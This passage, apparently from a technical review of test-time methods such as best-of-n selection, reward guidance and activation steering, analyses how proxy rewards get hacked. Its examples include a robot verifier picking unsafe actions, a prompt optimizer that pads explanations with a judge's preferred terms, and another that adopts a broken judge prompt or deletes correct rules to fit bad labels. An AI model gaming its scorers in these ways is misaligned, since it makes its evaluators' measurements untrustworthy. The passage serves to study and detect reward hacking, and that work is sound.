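Reward hacking can also affect physical safety. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies a model that turns camera images and instructions into robot movements. At each decision, the model proposes up to 75 short sequences of actions. A verifier simulates each sequence and scores it for safety and progress, and the robot carries out the highest-scoring one before planning again.

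The robot itself was simulated, so the researchers could compare a perfect verifier with deliberately flawed ones. One flawed verifier misjudged object positions by about 10 centimeters, and two others made the simulated arm respond too strongly or too weakly. Over 60 tasks, the results were:

| | Safe completion | Safety violations |
|---|---|---|
| One candidate | 43.8% | 10.3% |
| Best-of-75, flawed verifiers | 47.0% | 9.1% |
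| Best-of-75, perfect verifier | 49.8% | 4.5% |

On average, selection still helped a little, and the flaws mostly reduced its benefit. But some tasks got much worse: for one group of tasks near simulated people, with an arm model that responded too strongly, safe completion fell from 82 percent at 30 candidates to 70 percent at 75. Khattar and colleagues picked such groups after seeing the results, so these examples show what can go wrong but not how often it does. The predicted reward also fell in this group, so it doesn't fit the usual pattern, in which the proxy rises while the true reward falls.

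Counting the unsafe actions that the verifier judged safe gives better evidence. Khattar and colleagues replayed saved decisions for the verifier with position errors and allowed only actions that looked safe. The number of unsafe choices rose from 95 with five candidates to 161 with 75 candidates. The five-candidate count leaves out 268 decisions where none of the candidates looked safe. A stricter safety filter can't remove these unsafe actions if it relies on the same mistaken predictions.

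The best setting of soft selection raised safe completion at 75 candidates by about 4 points for both arm errors, but by only 1.3 points for the position error. Reweighting safety and progress had mixed effects and made results worse when the simulated arm responded too weakly.

### Guidance that follows the scorer's mistakes

A selection method can only choose among samples the base model produces. Guidance can push an output in any direction that raises the reward model's score, including directions that raise it only because the reward model is wrong. This risk is separate from the plug-in bias, which distorts guided outputs even when the reward is correct.

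The usual shortcuts for estimating h can make the problem worse. *Meta Flow Maps enable scalable reward alignment* (Potaptchik, Saravanan and colleagues, 2026) points out that many methods score only the average of the possible finished images. If the noisy image could become either a cat or a dog, the average may resemble neither. A reward model trained on clear pictures may give that average a meaningless score, and its gradient would then point in an arbitrary direction.

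A Meta Flow Map is a network that generates a plausible finished image from a noisy one in a single step. Different random inputs give different finished images, so the sampler can average the reward over many of them with little compute. One version weights each finished image by exp(r), where r is its reward, and steers toward the weighted average without using the reward's gradient. This should avoid errors from scoring blurry, unrealistic images, but not a reward model's errors in ranking realistic ones.

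Potaptchik and colleagues report that, for several rewards on ImageNet, one steered sample scored higher than the best of 1000 samples from the base model, using much less compute. The best of 1000 typically falls in the top 0.1 percent of the base model's scores. The reward model's mistakes matter most for samples that score even higher, so the higher scores don't by themselves show that the images are better.

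One way to check for reward hacking is to guide the sampler with one reward model and score its samples with another that wasn't used in the optimization. If the first score keeps rising with guidance strength while the second falls, the sampler is probably hacking the reward. Human ratings are a stronger check, since two reward models trained on similar preferences may make the same mistakes.

Human raters found that the images Guimarães and Perona selected with a reward model matched their prompts more often than single images did. The evidence for guidance is weaker because neither Kim nor Hu and colleagues used a fully independent judge. Their experiments show that guidance raises the scores it targets, but they don't rule out reward hacking.

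Activation steering usually doesn't use a reward during sampling. But if a developer uses a judge's scores to choose the vector, layer and strength, those scores become a proxy reward, and the developer may pick a setting that scores well because of the judge's biases.

### Prompts that learn the judge's vocabulary

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes several months of automatic prompt optimization for reviewing contracts and code. In one case, a language model flagged problems in contract clauses and explained them, and a judge model checked whether each explanation agreed with a human reviewer's. The optimizer revised the prompt so that every explanation began with standard wording full of the judge's preferred terms. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1 to 80.0 percent, but the system was no more precise at finding real problems.

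This is a clear example of reward hacking through a prompt, although the size of the jump is uncertain. The jump comes from a single run, and the test sets with scored explanations had at most 19 cases each. No single set of fewer than 65 cases could produce both percentages, so they probably combine several sets or cover different numbers of cases.

Other failures came from the software around the judge. In an early prototype, an optimizer revised a judge's prompt to bring its ratings of code closer to reference ratings. It replaced the scoring instructions with a placeholder, and the judge began returning text that the evaluation program couldn't read, so the program recorded a default score of 3 for everything. Because 3 was close to the average human rating, the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system adopted the broken prompt.

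In another case, a data error labeled a contract with missing tax clauses as acceptable, and the optimizer deleted the correct tax rules from the prompt to match the label. A reader can spot such a deletion in the prompt, which is an advantage over best-of-n, where the scorer's mistake leaves no written trace.

Four rounds of revisions to the judge's instructions did little to improve it. Its exact agreement with the reference ratings for 54 code directories stayed between 43 and 46 percent. Making the judge write its explanation before its score raised agreement to 52 percent. Only 15 of the directories had human ratings, and a model calibrated on those supplied the ratings for the other 39.

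Wahi therefore lets fixed checks overrule the judge. A program rejects prompt changes that break the output format or add too many examples, and reverses changes that lower the pass rate. Over about 50 rounds, these checks rejected or reversed 13 changes. Another safeguard is a test case that no honest answer can pass, so a perfect score signals cheating. Separate test cases catch a prompt that is overfitted to its examples, but if the same judge scores them, they won't catch a prompt that is tuned to the judge's vocabulary.

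### Whether a bounded KL makes selection safer

There is a good argument that selection is safer than shifting. For a given n, best-of-n has a limited KL divergence from the base model and can make no output more than n times as likely. If an exploit has a base probability of one in a million, best-of-16 returns it at most 16 times in a million. A new prompt or a strong steering vector could make the same exploit appear in every answer.

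Best-of-n sampling protects much less against exploits that are already common in the base model's outputs. If 5 percent of those outputs contain a trick that earns the top score, best-of-16 returns one of them 56 percent of the time, and best-of-64 does so 96 percent of the time.

The KL bound is also a weak limit on how much the average scoring error can grow. In a framework paper on reward hacking, Wahi notes that if the error always lies within a range of width M, its average can change by at most M√(KL/2). For best-of-4, this allows a change of up to 0.56M. From n = 20 onward, the bound is larger than M and adds no constraint, because the average can never change by more than M.

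A smaller KL divergence doesn't even imply less exposure to the proxy's errors. Wahi gives a counterexample with three equally likely outputs, all with a true reward of zero. The proxy wrongly gives the second output a reward of 1. One method can either stay at the base distribution or move to probabilities of 0.70, 0.15 and 0.15, a KL divergence of 0.280. The other can either stay at the base or move to 0.33, 0.40 and 0.27, a divergence of 0.013. The largest average overestimate is 0.33 for the first method and 0.40 for the second, because only the smaller move makes the second output more likely. The example concerns the size of the overestimate, not a decline in quality, since the true reward is zero throughout.

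### Five outputs and two flawed proxies

Wahi also works through an example with five possible outputs. Proxy A overrates two rare outputs, d and e, while proxy B overrates a, the most common one.

| Output | Base probability | True reward | Proxy A | Proxy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.500 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.90 |
| b | 0.300 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 0.160 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 0.035 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
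| e | 0.005 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

The comparison includes exact tilting with λ up to 20, best-of-n with up to 4,096 draws, and a simple stand-in for prompting. The stand-in can shift probability only along one fixed direction, from a toward e or back, and up to a set strength. The base model's average true reward is 0.31.

| Method | Proxy A, best setting | Proxy A, strongest setting | Proxy B, strongest setting |
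|---|---|---|---|
| Exact tilting | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.09 |
| Prompt stand-in | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.04 |
| Best-of-n | 0.68 | 0.10 | 0.00 |

With proxy A, best-of-n performs best of the methods at eight draws but worst at 4,096, when it almost always returns e. The prompt stand-in avoids that collapse because it can't concentrate on e alone. Its limits don't help with proxy B, because the bad output is already common and easy to reach.

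The two proxies also show that the size of the KL divergence is a poor guide to whether the true reward rises or falls. Best-of-8 under proxy A has a divergence of 1.11 and more than doubles the true reward, while best-of-4 under proxy B has a divergence of only 0.49 and cuts the true reward from 0.31 to 0.05. A divergence limit strict enough to rule out best-of-4 under proxy B would also rule out best-of-8 under proxy A.

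The example shows that the ranking of the methods can depend on where the scorer makes mistakes. It can't show which family is more prone to hacking in practice, because Wahi's framework paper reports no new experiments with language models and the prompt stand-in isn't a model of how real prompts behave. Real reward models probably make both kinds of mistake. The three that made programming results worse from the first extra candidate behaved like proxy B, while Eurus-RM-7B, which helped at two candidates and did harm at 32, behaved more like proxy A.

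## Using both together

Shifting and selection can make up for each other's weaknesses. Selection can return a good output only if one appears among the candidates, and shifting applies the same change to every output, including those it makes worse. Shifting first makes good candidates more common, and selecting afterward removes the failures.

Shifting can also raise accuracy when drawing more samples no longer helps. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* shows that a verifier that sometimes accepts wrong answers limits the accuracy of resampling, whatever the compute budget. In the earlier example of an imperfect checker, the model was right 30 percent of the time and its accepted answers were right 79 percent of the time, however many samples it drew. If a better prompt raises the model's own accuracy to 50 percent, the accuracy of its accepted answers rises to 90 percent.

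### Selection can choose a mode that guidance misses

Dandapanthula and Boffi give the cleanest proof that selection can repair a failure of guidance. It uses their example of two equal modes with rewards of 0 and −R, in which plug-in guidance reaches the better mode only half the time. If the sampler runs n guided samples and returns the one with the highest reward, it reaches the better mode with probability

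1 − 2^(−n).

The reward provides no gradient for guidance, so each run is equally likely to end in either mode. Selection fails only if all n independent runs miss the better mode, which happens with probability (1/2)^n.

In a simulation with 1,000 groups of samples, selection found the better mode 74.0 percent of the time with two samples, 93.1 percent with four and 99.6 percent with eight. The formula gives 75.0, 93.8 and 99.6 percent.

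Guidance does nothing in this example, so best-of-n over unguided samples would succeed just as often, and the theorem doesn't show that the combination beats selection alone. The combination also doesn't reproduce the tilted distribution. With λR = 2, exact tilting samples from the better mode 88 percent of the time. Best-of-3 comes very close to this, and a larger n overshoots it.

Guidance can contribute when the reward also varies within each mode. Dandapanthula and Boffi tested this with a base model that samples evenly from 18 squares of a checkerboard and a reward that peaks smoothly near the center. Exact samples from the tilted distribution had a total variance of 0.46, compared with 1.93 for one-particle guidance and 1.40 for eight-particle guidance. The guided samples were too spread out overall because many stayed in squares far from the peak, even though guidance makes samples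 bunch too tightly within a single mode. Combining best-of-n with reward damping brought the samples much closer to the tilted distribution.

Dandapanthula and Boffi prompted the image generator FLUX.1-dev for a roadside diner with a neon sign reading "ECLIPSE DINER". They scored each image by the probability that a vision-language model answered yes when asked whether "ECLIPSE" was the main readable text. They generated 20 images with each method and used them to estimate the average score of the best of n images.

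| | n = 1 | n = 2 | n = 4 | n = 8 | n = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reward guidance | 0.781 | 0.857 | 0.885 | 0.899 | 0.904 |
| One-particle guidance | 0.626 | 0.761 | 0.840 | 0.879 | 0.901 |
| Eight-particle guidance | 0.776 | 0.851 | 0.881 | 0.897 | 0.910 |
| Damped guidance | 0.826 | 0.863 | 0.887 | 0.904 | 0.914 |

One-particle guidance lowered the score it was meant to raise, and selection recovered almost all of the loss. Damped guidance scored higher than unguided sampling at every number of images, but at 16 images the difference was only 0.01, well within the margin of error. Selecting between two unguided images helped more than damping the guidance on a single image.

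The rows hold the number of images equal but not the compute. An unguided image took 7 to 15 seconds, and a one-particle guided image took 11 to 23. Eight damped images scored 0.904, the same as 16 unguided ones, and took about a quarter less time, so the combination may be slightly more efficient. However, this is one prompt. The same vision-language model also guided, selected and graded the images, so the scores don't show whether people would find the signs easier to read.

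### When a shift wastes the later draws

A shift that improves the average output can make selection less useful by reducing variety. Suppose the base model's rewards are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and a shift raises the mean to 1 but halves the standard deviation. The average reward of the best candidate is then:

| Candidates | Base model | Shifted model |
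|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 1.51 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 1.88 |
| 64 | 2.34 | 2.17 |

The shift stops helping at about 27 candidates. Wang and colleagues saw the same reversal when they compared guidance strengths in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. A developer should therefore tune the shift with the number of candidates the system will use, since the best setting for a single output may be too strong when selecting among 64. Some methods design the shift to make the candidates more varied.

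### Listing ideas before solving

*GuidedSampling* (Handa, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) varies the prompt between groups of candidates. The model first names different theorems or concepts that might help with the problem, one at a time, until it reaches a limit or has no more to suggest. It then writes several solutions using each one.

One problem is to find the maximum of (x − y)/(x⁴ + y⁴ + 6). Of 1,000 ordinary samples from the model, 892 used the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means, which consistently led to a wrong answer. With GuidedSampling, only 77 of 1,000 used it, and the rest used other approaches.

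Handa and colleagues also give a condition under which the method raises the success rate of a single draw. Let P be the probability that the model proposes a relevant concept, and suppose that any relevant concept makes success at least k times as likely. The method helps if P × k is above 1. For example, if a relevant concept triples the chance of success, the method helps when the model proposes relevant concepts more than a third of the time.

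Handa and colleagues report an average gain in pass@k of 16.01 percent over repeated sampling, and about 21.6 percent for pass@50. In absolute terms, average pass@50 rose from 48.2 to 60.2 percent. The two methods used nearly the same number of model calls, 104.75 compared with 100. But they chose the number of concepts that gave the best results, which favors their method.

Part of the gain may also come from guessing. On GPQA-Diamond, the science benchmark, pass@50 for Gemma-3-27B rose from 70.2 to 92.4 percent. Each multiple-choice question has four options, so 50 random guesses would almost always include the right one. A method that spreads its answers over more options can raise pass@50 without improving the model's reasoning.

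The method fails when the model proposes few distinct concepts. On the programming benchmark HumanEval, Qwen2.5-3B proposed only 1.13 per problem, and its pass@50 fell below that of repeated sampling. When it used concepts from Llama-3.2-3B instead, it beat repeated sampling by 3.65 points. On CommonSenseQA, where useful concepts are hard to define, pass@50 fell from 98.9 to 95.7 percent.

A wider pool of samples also makes the final choice harder. With majority voting, GuidedSampling averaged 35.9 percent accuracy across two models and four benchmarks, compared with 32.8 percent for repeated sampling. It was better in three of the eight model-benchmark pairs, tied in one and worse in four. On MATH, a set of competition-style mathematics problems, voting accuracy rose from 51.2 to 64.2 percent for Qwen but fell from 50.4 to 43.4 percent for Llama. Voting succeeds when the right answer is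 the most common one, while pass@50 requires it to appear only once, so shifting the output distribution can improve one measure and worsen the other.

### Steering candidates apart

Activation steering usually pushes every output in the same direction, but it can also push answers away from each other. In *Test-time Diverse Reasoning by Riemannian Activation Steering*, Tran Ho Khanh, Zhu and colleagues generate several answers at once and treat their activations as arrows in a high-dimensional space. Two arrows span no area if they point the same way and the most area if they are at right angles. Their method, SPREAD, searches for a fixed-length steering vector for each answer so that the arrows span as much volume as possible.

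SPREAD recalculates the vectors after 100, 600, 1,100 and 1,600 tokens. It applies them at the network's last layer, where a vector adds a nearly fixed amount to each token's logit. In effect, each answer is slightly biased toward its own set of words until the next update.

The comparison used the same model and temperature with and without steering. On MATH500, the weaker of two steering strengths raised the share of problems with at least one right answer in eight of ten combinations of model and temperature. On the harder OlympiadBench, it did so in only five of ten, no better than chance. A judge model counted almost the same number of different approaches on MATH500 in both conditions. For Qwen2.5-1.5B at a temperature of 0.8, for example, it counted 3.03 per problem with steering and 2.97 without, so it is unclear whether the MATH500 gains come from more varied reasoning.

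*Exploring Diverse Generation Paths via Inference-Time Stiefel Activation Steering* (Zhu, Cheung and colleagues, 2026) describes a related method, STARS, which updates the vectors at every token and keeps them at right angles to one another. A fast approximation makes this practical, adding at most two seconds per question. In one test, models wrote 20 test cases per program with and without STARS, again at equal temperatures. With Qwen3-1.7B at a temperature of 1, STARS raised the share of program lines that the test cases ran from 60 to 91 percent.

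Most of that gain can't come from variety among the tests, because the coverage of a single test also rose, from 57 to 82 percent. Steering evidently fixed a problem other than lack of variety in this model's outputs, since 72 percent of the steered tests were free of syntax errors, compared with 18 percent of the unsteered ones. Gemma 1.1 2B is a better example of the intended trade-off. Its line coverage rose from 5 to 35 percent, while the share of its tests without syntax errors fell from 90 to 80 percent.

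On a test of generating scientific ideas, steering Qwen2.5-3B at a temperature of 0.2 raised a score for the number and variety of ideas from 2.68 to 5.09 out of 10. Ordinary sampling at a temperature of 1 scored 5.42, so raising the temperature alone increased the score slightly more than steering alone did. Steering at a temperature of 1 raised the score to 5.81. Zhu and colleagues measure only the pool of ideas and don't select from it, so their results don't show whether the extra variety leads to a better final answer.

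### Learning a shift from the first candidates

Best-of-n normally discards every candidate but the winner. Tang, Chen and Cavallaro (2025), in *CarBoN*, use the discarded candidates to improve later ones:

1. Spend half the budget on ordinary samples.
2. Score them with a process reward model, which grades the steps of a solution.
3. Find a steering vector and a temperature that make the top-scoring answers as likely as possible, with a penalty on the vector's length.
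4. Spend the other half of the budget on samples from the shifted model.
5. Choose the final answer from both halves.

The vector acts just before the logits, as in SPREAD, so the fitting step can reuse stored logits without running the language model again. Kanai, Yoshida and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time reward-guided alignment of language models by importance sampling on pre-logit space*, also work at this point in the network, using reward-guided importance sampling.

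Tang and colleagues compared ordinary sampling with CarBoN, using the same total number of samples, N, for each and choosing the final answer by weighted voting. Each cell gives accuracy on MATH-500, first for ordinary sampling and then for CarBoN.

| | N = 8 | N = 64 | N = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 42.0 → 43.0 | 48.6 → 51.0 | 50.8 → 51.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 56.8 → 57.6 | 61.6 → 62.2 | 62.2 → 63.4 |
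| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 56.4 → 55.0 | 62.0 → 62.4 | 62.2 → 64.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 73.6 → 74.2 | 75.6 → 77.2 | 76.8 → 77.8 |

CarBoN with 64 samples matched or beat ordinary sampling with 256 for all four models, which Tang and colleagues describe as up to a fourfold saving. But its margin was at most 0.4 points, or two problems out of 500. Ordinary sampling improves so slowly at this stage that it needs many more samples for even a small gain in accuracy. With eight samples, CarBoN has only four answers to learn from, and it made one model worse.

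The learned temperature was higher for harder problems and larger budgets. A higher temperature helps prevent the second half of the samples from being near copies of the best answers in the first half. For Llama-3.2-1B with 256 samples, the vector alone raised accuracy by 0.4 points and the temperature alone lowered it by 0.2, while the two together raised it by 1.0.

Tang and colleagues prove that the shift raises a lower bound on the expected reward if it makes the highest-reward answer more likely. The guarantee is weak because the hard part is finding such a shift from a few imperfectly scored samples. CarBoN also takes longer than fully parallel sampling because the second half can't start until the first finishes.

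### Putting good answers back into the prompt

Examples in the prompt can shift a model's outputs without access to its logits. For cases where good responses are too rare for selection to find, *Best-of-Better-N* proposes retrieving high-reward examples relevant to the user's request and putting them in the prompt before drawing candidates.

*Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation with Evolving In-Context Demonstrations* (2026) tests a version that takes its examples from the model's own successes. The model first tries every question in a set a few times. Questions it answers correctly at least once leave the queue, and their solutions become examples. For each remaining question, the system finds the most similar questions and adds any solutions it has for them to the prompt, so the prompts change as the model solves more questions.

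A controlled comparison on the 198 questions of GPQA-Diamond tested prompts with similar examples against a fixed prompt, using the same number of samples per question. The prompts with examples were longer and so needed more compute. With six samples, the share of questions with at least one right answer was 85.9 percent with similar examples and 82.3 percent with the fixed prompt. With eight, the shares were 87.9 and 85.9 percent, a difference of four questions. Eight random guesses among four options would include the right answer 90 percent of the time, so these results are weak evidence of better reasoning.

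The full method also uses the answer key to determine which questions are solved. In ordinary use, a test suite or reward model would have to replace the key, and any wrong answer it accepted would become an example for other questions. According to the paper, even correct examples can make results worse if they are poorly matched.

### Using the same scorer twice

If the same proxy reward drives both the shift and the selection, its errors affect the output twice. Suppose a shift reproduces the distribution of best-of-16. Running best-of-16 on the shifted model then gives exactly the distribution of best-of-256 from the base model, because each of the 16 candidates is already equivalent to the best of 16 base-model samples. A developer who had found the scorer safe up to 32 candidates would exceed that limit without noticing.

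Combining the two methods also weakens the protection against rare exploits. If an exploit appears in one in a million samples, best-of-16 alone returns it at most 16 times in a million. If a shift first makes the exploit 1,000 times as likely, best-of-16 can return it about 1.6 percent of the time.

CarBoN uses the same reward model to choose the answers it learns from and to pick the final answer. Its accuracy gains are still real because they were measured against an answer key. The FLUX experiment has no such independent check. The concern about using one reward model for both steps applies less clearly to *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (Lin and Zhang, 2026), which reports that its method increased both the coverage of good responses and robustness to reward hacking.

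An obvious safeguard is to shift the model with one scorer and select among its samples with another. If 5 percent of the shifted candidates contain a trick that the first scorer overrates, selecting with that scorer makes the trick far more common, as in the earlier example. Selecting with a second scorer unaffected by the trick would leave it at about 5 percent. None of the combined-method experiments described above compares one scorer with two with everything else the same.

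A simple calculation suggests that averaging two scorers and using the average for both steps can work better than using a different scorer for each step. Suppose true rewards and the errors of scorers A and B are all independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 1. Shifting the model by the equivalent of best-of-16 with A, then selecting the best of 16 samples with A, gives an average true reward of 2.0. Selecting with B instead gives about 2.1, and using the average of A and B for both steps gives 2.3.

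Averaging the scorers isn't always possible, however, because gradient guidance needs a differentiable scorer. Some of the best scorers, such as a test suite or a person, can also assess only finished outputs. In these cases, it makes sense to guide with the scorer that can provide a signal during generation and use the more reliable one to make the final choice.

The benefit of a second scorer also depends on how often it makes the same mistakes as the first. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, which combines several generative or reward models in proof-of-concept experiments, concludes that the right weight for each model depends on both its quality and its correlation with the others. If B's errors were identical to A's, using B for the second step would give 2.0, the same as using A twice.
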